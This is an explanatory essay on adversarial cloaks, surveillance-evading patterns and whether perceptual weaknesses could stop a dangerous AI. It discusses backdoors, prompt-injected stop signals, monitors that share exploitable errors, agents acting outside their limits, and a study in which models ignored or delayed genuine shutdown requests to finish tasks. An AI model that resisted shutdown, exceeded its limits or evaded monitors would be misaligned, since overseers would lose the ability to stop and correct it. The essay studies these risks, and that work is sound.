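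Suppose each new model has a 20% chance of resisting a particular cloak, independently of the others. The chance that the cloak works against all of the first ten models is then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real models resemble one another, so the cloak might keep working for longer than this, but the chance that it works against every model can only fall as new ones appear.

New models can resist old cloaks without being robust in general. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made adversarial examples using leading image classifiers from 2015. The examples fooled other classifiers of the time but had almost no effect on much later ones. The later models still had weaknesses, and the researchers note that someone could design a new cloak to fool CLIP. A new cloak would not protect people whose photographs were already online with an old one.

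Some altered images keep working for longer. The Attack-Bard photographs from 2023 fooled o1 about as often as they had fooled GPT-4V. A user therefore can't tell in advance when a cloak will stop working. They may not find out when it does, because companies rarely let outsiders test their face-recognition models.

Glaze's developers compare their tool to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The comparison holds for new pictures, which artists can protect with the latest version. It is weaker for old pictures, because an antivirus update protects the whole computer from then on, while an updated cloak can't protect a copy that a forger has already saved.

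Whether a temporary cloak is worth using depends partly on what the artist would do without it. An artist who has to post work online to find customers gains some protection, at least against forgers who make no effort to remove the cloak, but one who posts work only because of the cloak could end up worse off. Hönig and colleagues emphasise the second case, while Glaze's developers say most artists already understand that the protection may not last.

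A website can change its CAPTCHA at any time, and learning to solve an old puzzle doesn't let a program past a check it already failed. But CAPTCHAs have to be easy for people, and as models improve, fewer of the puzzles that people find easy are still hard for machines.

### Patterns against surveillance cameras

Some people have tried to hide from recognition software by wearing or displaying special patterns. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported on a printed patch from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, that hid people from object-detection software. A designer at the DEF CON security conference instead presented clothes covered in imitation licence plates that cameras would read as real ones, according to *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* in Tom's Guide.

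At DEF CON in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a 2009 Toyota Yaris that he had covered with a computer-generated pattern. He had driven it past a camera made by Flock, whose cameras log passing vehicles and their licence plates. According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing. Bitdefender adds that the wheels had been a problem.

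TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Swearingen had run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detection programs tried. Probably no single pattern defeated all 11. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails against others, and that the search for one that works against many continues.

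The test on the Flock camera is much weaker evidence than the laboratory results. Press accounts describe a single drive, with no comparison drive by the same car without the pattern. These cameras make mistakes anyway, so one missed car can't show that the pattern was responsible. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that the city of Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time, though misreading a plate is a different error from missing a car. The press accounts also give no results for other angles, speeds or weather, or for the same camera after a software update.

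Academic tests can be narrow too. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested a patterned plate frame against one open-source plate reader whose model they could access.

The person wearing a pattern has a partial advantage in timing. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that the camera's operator has to choose a model first, and the wearer can then adapt to it. But Shan and colleagues argued in 2020 that worn patterns require full access to the model and stop working once the operator updates it. Wearers also seldom know which model a camera uses, or when that model changes.

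The advantage disappears if the operator keeps the video. The Flock camera recorded the patterned car clearly enough for a person to see it, so better software could later find it in the same recording. Like a cloaked photograph, the pattern would have to work against future models too.

### How long each protection lasted

The table shows how long each cloak had been available when researchers published strong evidence against it. For Nightshade, the first date is the date of the paper.

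| Cloak | Introduced | Failure published | Time between | What defeated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes, original | July 2020 | June 2021 | 11 months | Other face models, or targeted training |
| LowKey | January 2021 | June 2021 | 5 months | CLIP adapted to faces, or targeted training |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | June 2021 | 2 months | A newer face model, or targeted training |
| Glaze 1 | March 2023 | June 2024 | 15 months | Existing image tools, used to remove the cloak |
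| Nightshade | October 2023 | August 2025 | 22 months | A program built to remove cloaks |

Glaze would have lasted less than a year if we counted an earlier attack from late 2023, but Glaze's developers dispute how the researchers tested that attack.

General progress was enough to defeat the face cloaks, since a company could have overcome Fawkes by choosing a better model, even without knowing that Fawkes existed. Deliberate attempts to remove the art cloaks also succeeded, although Hönig and colleagues needed only ordinary tools. Targeted efforts can work sooner than general progress, but they usually require access to the protection. Glaze's developers kept its code secret to make such efforts harder, but this gave limited protection because Foerster and colleagues could train their program on examples produced by running the public tools.

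Image CAPTCHAs have stayed in use longer because Google could change the puzzles and add behavioural checks. People who set out to defeat them also succeeded, but they used object-detection methods that researchers had developed for other purposes.

The times in the table are upper limits on how long each cloak worked against a determined opponent. The tools that defeated Glaze already existed when it came out, so forgers could have used them from the first day and would have had no reason to tell anyone.

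## Whether perceptual weaknesses could serve as a last safeguard

Cloaks and CAPTCHAs work only as long as machines keep making certain errors. Some people have asked whether such errors could also help stop a dangerous AI system that no longer obeys people. This might work if capable systems keep perceptual weaknesses that people lack. The idea is attractive as a last resort because it would require neither the system's cooperation nor control of the computers it runs on.

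### The 2023 discussion

The idea that perceptual weaknesses could serve as a last safeguard came up in the online discussion of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. The essay distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, which people use to train or check it, for example by scoring its answers during training. It focuses mostly on the risk from weaknesses in helpers, because training would reward a main system for exploiting them. A main system with good intentions could have weaknesses of its own without necessarily being dangerous.

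One commenter pointed out that weaknesses could also be useful against a system with bad intentions. People might trick it into revealing something it was hiding, such as a server it had already hacked. The commenter thought it implausible that adversarial examples could defeat robot armies, but suggested that developers might ideally make systems robust in most ways and leave a few secret exceptions. However, the commenter added that these exceptions would matter most once AI systems could train themselves without people's consent, and by then the systems might be able to train the exceptions away. Overall, the commenter guessed that solving robustness would do more good than harm.

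One of the essay's authors agreed that weaknesses can be desirable in a main system, though not in helpers. But if robustness is achievable in practice, the author expected very capable systems to improve themselves until they were robust. A system might then keep its weaknesses for only a short time after becoming dangerous enough for people to need them. The author thought the weaknesses could still be useful as an early warning.

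Both were thinking mainly about testing a system, so relying on a weakness to stop one goes further than either of them did. It would work only if four things were true:

- The weakness still exists when people need it.
- People know about it, and the system has not repaired it.
- The system depends on the sensor concerned.
- The error leads to a safe stop and not to some other mistake.

### Exploitable errors in superhuman Go programs

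The board game Go provides good evidence that a highly capable system can still make exploitable errors. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their most successful attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then overlook that the opponent is about to capture it. The attack won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million positions per move, the attack still won 72%.

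Even amateurs can beat the attacking program at Go. It wins only by exploiting a specific error, and people can learn to do the same. Gleave (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that a Go expert on the team used the method to win 14 of 15 games against a highly ranked KataGo program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. The first trained KataGo on handmade examples of the attack. The second used nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The third replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, a different type of network. The table shows how often attackers won.

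| Defence | Original attack | Best new attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – |
| Training on handmade examples | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The amount of search varied between these tests, so the defences can't be ranked from the table. More search helped the defended programs. One attack on the version trained in nine rounds won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but 4% when it examined 4,096. At 65,536 positions per move, the best attacks still won 42% of games against that version and 56% against a version trained on handmade examples.

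Defending against a known attack took little effort compared with finding a new one, but a new attack always existed. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on capturing a ring of stones. Human players find these variations about equally easy to counter, but what the defended programs learned from one did not carry over to the others. The general weakness therefore lasted much longer than any one way of exploiting it.

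Go is a limited guide to perceptual weaknesses. KataGo receives the exact position of every stone, so its error is in judgement, not perception. The researchers could also query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and it did not learn during the games. A dangerous system might change over time, and people might have no copy to practise on.

In one respect, though, the Go results may understate how long weaknesses will last. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays far above human level, its opponents can only place stones or pass, and it learned by playing against an opponent. If even KataGo is difficult to make robust, a robot in an ordinary street may be harder still.

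### Whether the weakness would still exist

Attacks on current multimodal models suggest some weakness would probably remain. Nie and colleagues could usually make frontier models describe a false scene, and neither larger model size nor longer reasoning reliably prevented this. Text attacks show a similar pattern. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that even the most robust and capable models tested remained vulnerable to planted instructions.

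The main evidence against relying on perceptual weaknesses as a last safeguard is that particular weaknesses do not last long. Researchers defeated each of the five image cloaks, which exploited such weaknesses, within two years. Researchers could probably find a new method within a few months, but that would help little in an emergency, when people would need a particular method to work on a particular day.

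The incentive to repair weaknesses will also grow as more of the economy depends on AI. FAR.AI's essay suggests that spending on robustness could eventually rival all of today's spending on information security, and that AI could make the research cheaper. But AI would also help attackers, so the essay leaves open the possibility that even the most advanced systems will remain exploitable. Gleave expected weaknesses to last until just before AI transforms society, but "maybe not" in a superintelligence, the kind of system for which an emergency stop would be needed most.

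### Whether people would know about it and the system would not have repaired it

Developers may be unable to remove a weakness they know about. KataGo's developer began training it on examples of the ring attack in December 2022, but Tseng and colleagues still beat the May 2024 version. Years after OpenAI described typographic attacks, they still worked on some models.

In both cases, however, people were trying to repair the system from outside. A system trying to escape human control might look for its own weaknesses, and AI is becoming useful for this kind of work. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated method that finds weaknesses in commercial AI agents and shows where to repair them.

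A published weakness can end up in the next model's training data, so secrecy might delay a repair. But secrecy would also make the weakness harder to test. The few people who knew about it would have to test it again after every update, and each test could leave a record that the system or its developer could find. They might also have only one chance to use it, on a version they had never tested.

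A perceptual weakness can also serve as a safeguard only if someone is free to exploit it. Another commenter in the 2023 discussion noted that if an AI system had taken over the world, nobody would be in a position to exploit any weaknesses it still had.

### Whether the system would depend on the sensor

Some machines rely heavily on one type of sensor. Tesla's driver assistance relies on cameras, for example, and many drones rely on satellite navigation. If a dangerous machine were built this way, a false reading could affect everything it did.

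But a dangerous AI system might have no camera. An agent that works through code and text would never see a misleading sign or an altered photograph. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) collects incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits. Ten of its entries from 2026 come from evaluations or internal tests, and most of these involve software agents, including one that published a software package.

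One of those entries involved 1,200 agents. Even if every copy of a system had the same weakness, people would still have to get the misleading input to each one. A system with several kinds of sensor could compare their readings, and one that had detected an earlier attempt could stop relying on the affected sensor.

These incidents are not representative of future emergencies. Researchers run many more tests on software agents than on robots, so software is likely to dominate any such list. As frontier models control more robots, dependence on cameras could become more common.

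### Whether the result would be a safe stop

A perceptual error usually makes a system act on false information, and the resulting action may be worse than the one it would otherwise have taken. In the RoboSpoof test, blurred images made robots attempt a larger number of unsafe tasks. KataGo kept playing after it misjudged a ring of stones, and it lost. That was the result its opponent wanted, but a car that kept driving after a similar error could crash.

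The closest direct test of an outside stop signal uses text. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) put signals on websites to stop AI agents carrying out harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data. They counted how often an agent stopped as soon as it encountered the signal, excluding agents that had already refused the task.

The best of the four methods stopped agents 47.1% of the time on average, and the most favourable combination of method, agent and model reached 98.1%. Averaged over all four methods, the rate ranged from 8.9% for Gemma 4 to 46.2% for GPT-5.2. When agents were instructed in advance to ignore such signals, the best method's rate fell to 16.4%. A hostile system that expected a signal could prepare in the same way.

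The signals also stopped harmless agents. Without a signal, an agent based on GPT-5.2 completed 78.7% of its legitimate tasks. With the method that was best on average, it completed 22.0%, and with another method only 0.8%. These figures apply only if the agent always sees the signal. An agent that never visited the page, or read only part of it, would continue.

Lee and colleagues distinguish stopping an agent from disrupting it. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tested a tool that disrupts cyberattacks run by language models and found it effective more than 95% of the time. Defenders can therefore benefit from a weakness in an attacker's AI. But the tool works by making the attack go wrong, which may be enough to protect a computer network but far from enough to make a moving robot safe.

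Both studies involve text that a model reads correctly and then follows, so neither measures a perceptual error. Deceiving a system through images or sensors is less promising, because a false image contains no instruction to stop. Some systems do stop when they detect a fault or an obstacle, as the car did in the stereo-camera test. But that braking was the harm the test was designed to demonstrate, since stopping suddenly in traffic can cause a collision.

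### The combined odds

Several fairly likely conditions can be unlikely to hold together. Suppose each of the four has a 70% chance of being true, and they are independent. The chance that all four are true is:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, or 24%

The 70% is only illustrative, and the four are probably not independent. The chance that all four are true could be as high as 70% if they tend to be true in the same cases, or as low as zero if they tend to be true in different ones.

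Some links between these conditions would raise the combined chance. A weakness that has survived many years of training is probably hard to repair, so the system is less likely to have removed it. If that raised the chance that the weakness was unrepaired from 70% to 90%, the combined chance would be about 31%.

Other links would lower the odds that the safeguard works. People would turn to a last safeguard only after others had failed, which is more likely with an unusually capable system. Such a system is also more likely to have repaired its weaknesses, to have several sources of information and to notice an attempt to mislead it. Estimates based on ordinary systems would therefore be too high for the emergencies in which people would need the safeguard.

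The chance of a safe stop also looks much lower than 70% on present evidence. If it were 20% and the other three conditions stayed at 70%, the chance of meeting all four would be about 7%.

### The price of keeping a weakness

Using a weakness that nobody has managed to repair does little harm in itself, but people might delay a repair, or spend less on robustness, because they expect to need the weakness later. In the meantime, criminals could use it against systems that are working properly, for example to get unsafe pictures past a content filter. Most of Nie and colleagues' altered images got past GPT-5.5 in this way.

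Whether to keep a perceptual weakness as a safeguard depends on how likely it is to prevent a disaster, how likely criminals are to exploit it, and how harmful each event would be. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an emergency in which people need the weakness, and a 24% chance that it works. Keeping it would then have a 0.24% chance of preventing a disaster each year. If criminals could use it to cause equally serious harm, keeping it would cause more expected harm than it prevented once their chance of doing so passed 0.24% a year. If the disaster would be 100 times as harmful as the crime, the break-even point would rise to 24% a year.

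So the proposal isn't absurd if the emergency would be bad enough. But the result depends heavily on the chance that the weakness works. If that chance is 7%, the break-even point in the second case falls to 7% a year. Criminals would also have many opportunities to practise exploiting the weakness, while the people relying on it as a safeguard might have only one chance to use it.

The same weakness could also disable the systems that monitor a dangerous AI. Attacks often transfer between models, so a similarly built monitor could misread the same input. FAR.AI argues in its essay that this is especially serious for a helper AI that scores the main system during training, because the main system is then rewarded for finding the helper's errors. Gleave wrote that AI assistants and overseers used for alignment were "probably all exploitable".

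One view in the 2023 discussion was that helpers did not need to be fully robust, because human feedback could correct their errors as they appeared if people gave it often enough. On this view, a weak helper would mainly make training slower and more expensive. One of the essay's authors agreed that feedback would help, but doubted that people could always supply it before the main system learned to exploit the helper.

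If regular feedback does work, leaving weaknesses in place does less harm than FAR.AI feared. Regular feedback would not help much with a monitor that watches a finished system, because a single missed warning could let the system escape.

### Deliberately planted triggers

Developers could also plant a weakness, usually called a backdoor, instead of waiting to find one. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives an input that activates the backdoor. If only a few people could produce that input, the weakness would be harder for criminals to use.

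Some planted triggers are extremely hard to detect, at least in theory. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a trigger can depend on a secret key, much as a digital signature does. Someone who lacked the key and could only send the model inputs and read its answers would have no practical way to find even one input that made it behave differently from the original, unaltered model. For certain simple types of model, even someone with the full parameters and training data could not tell that a trigger had been planted.

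These proofs rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems efficiently. A very capable AI system might be the first to do so. The proofs also concern classifiers, and the stronger result does not cover the large multimodal models that control robots today. Stopping a robot safely would take much more than changing a classifier's answer.

The main objection is that a system might remove a trigger without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is sometimes possible, even without access to the model's parameters. The method uses regularities in the correct answers, so whether it works depends on the task. Ordinary further training may not be enough, since the 2022 paper showed that some triggers survive it.

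Other triggers may also be easier to uncover. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies triggers that a model learns only from the labels on its training data. Someone with full access to the model can reconstruct such a trigger from no more labelled examples than the attacker used to plant it. They would still have to obtain those examples, and the proof does not cover triggers planted in other ways, including those in the 2022 paper.

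Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues present hidden triggers as a danger to users, because whoever holds the key can control the model's answers without the users' knowledge. Anyone who stole the key would gain the same control. A developer who could plant a trigger could usually also build in an ordinary way to stop the system.

### Stops that do not depend on deception

Industrial machines have emergency-stop buttons, and nuclear reactors have rods that shut them down. Lee and colleagues note that these devices work because the ability to stop the process lies outside it. Cutting the power to a robot arm or shutting down the servers that run an AI agent likewise works regardless of what the system sees or believes.

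Such a stop works only if someone controls the power or the servers and the system is not running elsewhere. Cutting the power can also be dangerous, for example when a drone is in flight. But engineers can test the stop openly and repeatedly, and improving the system's perception does not weaken it.

Operators can also tell an AI agent to stop, which requires no deception but depends on the agent obeying. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents and developers at work. They asked seven models to respond as if the work were their own, and gave them a way to check that each request came from the authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often to finish the task.

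The researchers also ran tests without the check. In separate tests, they hid unauthorised stop requests in files and other data that the models read. The table shows results for four of the seven models on one set of tasks.

| Model | Ignored or delayed a genuine request, with check | Same, without check | Stopped for an unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
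| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Without the check, models that stopped readily for the operator also tended to stop for an outsider. The check reduced disobedience in all four models here, though not in every model on every set of tasks. A natural perceptual weakness has no equivalent check, because a misleading image has the same effect no matter who produces it.

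The stop requests worked much more often than the website signals that Lee and colleagues tested, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Biyani and colleagues used recordings of ordinary software work, while Lee and colleagues tried to stop agents that already had harmful instructions. A system trying to resist might ignore its operator far more than 3.6% of the time. Operators would then have to cut off its power or its access to computers, neither of which requires it to obey.
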